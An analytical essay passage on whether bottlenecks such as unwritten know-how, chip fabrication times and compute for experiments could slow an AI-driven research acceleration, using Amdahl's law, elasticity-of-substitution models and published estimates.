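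*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round reached the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The models had not trained on Epoch AI's past work, and a new employee might not meet the standard in the first week either. Some of the tasks, such as designing graphics, have little to do with AI research. So the test shows that general-purpose models lack some of one small organisation's know-how, but not that they would struggle to learn it. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

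## How far one slow stage holds back the whole

Suppose AI systems stay slow at one part of the work because the people who do it can't pass on what they know. How much this slows self-improvement depends on what share of the total time that part takes and whether faster work elsewhere can make up for it. The objection's first and fifth premises are that engineering gains must keep coming in some field and that no other route makes up for a delay there.

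### The speed-up formula

Suppose a project takes T months. AI can accelerate a share f of that time, and it makes this work s times as fast. The rest still takes (1 − f)T months, while the accelerated work takes fT/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

speed-up = T / ((1 − f)T + fT/s) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if only part of it can use extra processors. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

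| Share of the time that AI accelerates | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can accelerate only a third of a project, it hardly matters whether it is 10 or 100 times as fast as people. When AI can accelerate almost all of the project, the small amount of work that only people can do matters a great deal. Cutting that work from 10% of the project's original time to 1% raises the limit on the overall speedup from 10-fold to 100-fold. A modest amount of unwritten know-how could therefore hold back a very capable AI system if the system can neither learn it nor work around it.

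### A new chip process, with invented numbers

Suppose a new chip process takes 24 months to develop. Running wafers through the line takes 10 months, installing equipment takes 6, and working out what went wrong takes engineers 8. These numbers and the improvements in the table are invented.

| Months | People only | Diagnosis 10 times as fast | Same, with half the wafer runs | Diagnosis only twice as fast |
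|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer runs | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Equipment installation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Engineering diagnosis | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 16.8 | 11.8 | 20 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.43 | 2.03 | 1.2 |

Making diagnosis ten times faster saves about seven months. Even instant diagnosis would leave 16 months of wafer runs and installation. If AI also halves the number of wafer runs by choosing better experiments, the total falls to 11.8 months, about half the original time.

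The last column could represent an AI system that lacks the plant's unwritten know-how. It diagnoses faults only twice as fast as people and can't avoid any wafer runs, so the process takes 20 months instead of 11.8. Of the 8.2 months lost, slower diagnosis accounts for 3.2 and the extra wafer runs for 5. In this example, know-how saves more time by letting the system skip wafer runs than by speeding up diagnosis.

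If the AI system learns the missing know-how during its first process and retains it, the 8.2-month delay happens only once. If every new process needs new know-how, each one takes about 70% longer and progress stays slower. Neither case limits how far progress can eventually go.

The sum also holds only if the stages don't overlap. In a real fab, engineers study one batch while the next is still in the line, so faster diagnosis might save less than seven months. But testing several ideas at once, as in the valve example, would reduce the total time spent on wafer runs.

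### Waiting for wafers, machines and concrete

An engineer who develops AI tools at a Samsung fab in the United States writes that much of this waiting is physical. Fabs making the most advanced chips have usually needed one to two years of wafer runs, each lasting months, to raise their yields. An EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in the fab, and customers wait 12 to 18 months from order to delivery. Some faults in new equipment appear only after weeks or months of use, and concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Building an advanced fab takes two to four years.

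The engineer explains that simulation can't yet replace the wafer runs, partly because steps far apart affect each other and partly because some faults appear only when a plant is processing a thousand wafers a day.

The engineer then estimates what would happen if AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed arrived tomorrow. The capacity to make advanced chips, now growing about 14% a year, would grow 16.8% to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years. After three years, it would be only about 8% to 11% larger than without the AI. The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in an advanced fab except maintenance and repair.

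The author calls this estimate a guess, made by raising the 14% growth rate by 20% to 30%. It also depends much more on how long physical processes take than on know-how. The engineer assumes that AI would take over the work of process, equipment and yield engineers and remove every constraint from office work. So the estimate is evidence that chip production would be slow even if AI systems had all the know-how they needed, but it doesn't support the premise that AI would be slow to acquire that know-how.

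The essay also counts ASML's machines inconsistently, giving about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and about 65 a year in others. ASML sold 300 new lithography machines of all kinds in 2025, including 66 in the third quarter, so the quarterly figure can't be for EUV machines alone. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives EUV sales of €11.6 billion for the year. At the engineer's price of about $300 million each, that is roughly 45 machines. The yearly figure is much closer, though probably somewhat high.

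The engineer would take AI's effect on chipmaking more seriously if AI helped ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML is expanding, but more slowly than that. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, which would be a 69% increase in total. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reports that ASML expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in both years and is looking into a further expansion. Money can evidently speed up the supply of machines, within limits.

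The estimate covers too short a period to show how fast chip production could eventually grow. If a fab takes two to four years to build, AI that arrived tomorrow could add hardly any fabs within two to three years, however good it was. The estimate supports a delay of a few years in the chip-production loop, but it is weak evidence for permanently slower growth and no evidence for a ceiling.

### When more thinking can replace experiments

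The speed-up formula treats the slow stage as fixed, which is too pessimistic if better thinking can reduce the number of wafer runs, as it did in the invented example. AI research raises a similar question, because a company needs both researchers to think of ideas and computing power to test them. How much faster could its research go with vastly more research labour but no more chips?

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that keeps its costs down will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits progress. A common formula for total research effort R, using computing power K and labour L, is

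R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on computing power. The table shows what happens to R if the two weights are equal, K stays the same and labour grows enormously. The cases σ = 0 and σ = 1 are limits of the formula.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
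| 1 (in between) | 10 | 100 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 |

Ten thousand AI researchers for every human researcher could therefore double a company's research or multiply it more than 2,000-fold, depending on a small difference in σ.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the in-between case for research in general. It gives mental work a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. Ten times as much mental work would then produce about five times as much research effort, and a thousand times as much would produce about 126 times. For the same increases, the speed-up formula with f set to 0.7 would give speed-ups of only 2.7 and 3.3 times. The paper also allows for a one-off delay of a few years before extra research effort leads to better technology.

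Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. Using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they looked at how each company's mix of computing power and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, so the two inputs looked like good substitutes.

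But the largest AI models also grew much larger in those years. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, experiments became more expensive even though computation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

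Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training each year. A later estimate puts the share of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing power used for experiments at about 90%, with 10% used for final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but this estimate is hard to reconcile with their assumption.

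The gap between the two estimates reflects a disagreement about how well small experiments predict results in large models. If researchers can predict from a run a thousandth of the size how an idea will perform in a large model, they can try a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant. If AI systems became better at it than people, more thinking would produce more useful experiments from the same chips. Judging which small results will hold is part of research taste, so a company with less of this unwritten know-how needs more chips and is held back more by a shortage of them.

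### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They avoid having to know σ by looking at how much research effort rises when AI gets better, whatever the reason. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

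Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI capability with Epoch AI's index and put the third quantity at about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a rise of 4.5 points is enough to double research effort, which they express as a gain in research effort of about 15% for each point.

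They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas meeting the threshold would require nearly a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. The staff's estimate is also probably too high, and labour is only one input to research.

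So the loop was probably not sustaining itself over that period. But 9% is an average. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since then.

In this model, the effect of missing know-how depends on how the gap changes as AI improves. If the gap halves AI researchers' productivity at every level of capability, each extra point of capability still raises research effort by the same percentage, so progress is slower but the threshold doesn't change. Burtsev similarly finds that higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress without changing whether improvements build on each other.

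Alternatively, know-how could become a bigger obstacle as everything else gets easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point would otherwise raise research effort by 20%, and missing know-how cuts this to 13%. The loop then falls below the threshold for sustaining itself. If the gain would otherwise have been 40%, the same proportional cut leaves it at 26%, well above the threshold. Missing know-how could therefore be decisive if the loop is close to the threshold, but only slow it down if it is far above.

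Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a loop could accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, and AI helps to improve only one. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each process like this:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

The same speed-up formula applies when the processes are measured in compute instead of months. If the two processes use the same amount of compute at first, making the second ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and no improvement to it can raise the total more than twofold. Progress therefore speeds up only temporarily unless AI starts to improve the first process too. If unwritten know-how keeps AI from improving the first process, this limit holds, but only until people or AI can improve that process.

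### The case for software running on while chip production lags

Forethought has made the most optimistic case, arguing in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first AI systems able to automate AI development fully might create dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model may take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress, but finds plausible ways around them.

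*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quantifies this case, holding chips and human staff constant. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over more of the tasks in AI research and also does the tasks it has already taken over with less computing power. Tadepalli scores each kind of improvement, and both scores must be above 1. If either improvement is too slow, progress eventually slows down.

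Tadepalli's central estimates are scores of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. In simulations that varied the inputs across the range of published estimates, both scores were above 1 in 49% of runs, though Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability. Efficiency was the lower score in 80% of runs.

This weakens the objection, because unwritten know-how would mainly slow the rate at which AI takes over tasks, and that rate has more room to fall. On the central estimate, the score would still be about 1.15 if AI took over tasks at a third of the expected speed. The simulations give a lower median score of 2.01, so there the speed could fall by about half.

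But Tadepalli measures this speed by how long a task takes a skilled person, using tasks from METR's tests. A two-hour task that depends on taste may be much harder for AI than a two-day task with a clear answer. The model also assumes that the share of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking towards zero. If AI could never do more than a share α of the tasks, total research output could rise to at most

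(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people produce alone. Here σ describes how well one research task can stand in for another. If no task can, σ is 0 and the limit is 1/(1 − α), the same as in the speed-up formula, so people who kept 10% of the tasks would hold the total to tenfold. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same 10% would allow about a 370-fold increase. Permanently human know-how would therefore put a ceiling on research output, but the ceiling could be very high.

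AI companies can also keep getting more chips while chip production grows slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Since the capacity to make advanced chips grows by only about 14% a year, most of that growth must come from elsewhere, such as better chips and a larger share of production going to AI. That share can't keep rising forever, but for now slow growth in the number of fabs holds AI back less than it might seem.

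Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms, better hardware and more spending together multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of three. If hardware stopped improving and spending stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast as now to maintain the overall pace. An increase that large isn't implausible if AI takes over most of the research, though keeping it up for years would be harder.

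### The case that chips would hold software back

Epoch AI has argued that if insight and experiments are complements, a software-driven acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes this argument but disputes the conclusion. OpenAI's heavy use of computing power for experiments makes Epoch AI's worry reasonable, since a company would be unlikely to spend so much on experiments if clever staff could easily do without them.

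Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use the in-between case for σ and give computing power about two thirds of the weight in research. If the supply of chips is fixed, only research labour, which has the remaining third, can grow. This divides the return to extra labour by about three, which puts it below the level needed for acceleration. If they are right, Tadepalli's central estimate is too optimistic, because the model behind it includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power those researchers need for experiments.

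Better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T through

C = min(A, T) × T.

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. But the paper gives a reason to doubt that real AI research works this way. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs mainly because their computing budgets kept growing. With a fixed budget, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

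There is also some direct evidence that AI agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR researchers had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed cost people about $2,500, and people's returns fell off much more slowly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but picks only the low apples. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, and a better model may find more improvements. Still, we would expect such results if agents lacked some of the know-how that lets people keep finding improvements.

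The two cases are compatible if σ changes over time. Whitfill suggests that AI progress might accelerate for a while and then fizzle when σ falls below 1. This economic pattern seems plausible to me, because a company would presumably use up the easy ways of saving computing power first, and the remaining experiments would be harder to avoid.

In that case, the limit on software would rise each time new chips arrived. A fixed stock of chips would cap progress, but with a growing stock, progress would continue at a slower rate that depended partly on how fast companies could make more and better chips. Know-how inside fabs would then affect self-improvement as a whole, though much of the wait for new chips would still come from physical processes.

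The length of each development cycle also limits that rate. In Burtsev's model, even if research took almost no time, an improvement could grow by at most a fixed factor per cycle. If that factor is 1.5, an early gain grows 2.25-fold in a year with a six-month cycle, which is typical of software. With a two-year cycle, closer to that of a new chip process, it grows only about 1.22-fold. Where chips limit only how many copies of a better model a company can run, Burtsev finds that they delay deployment but don't change the feedback itself.

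None of these arguments settles whether software alone could keep improving for long. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill review the possible bottlenecks, including data, training and experiments, and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Missing know-how in chip production would slow self-improvement only if software progress first ran short of computing power and the missing know-how then added substantially to the months that wafers and machines already take.
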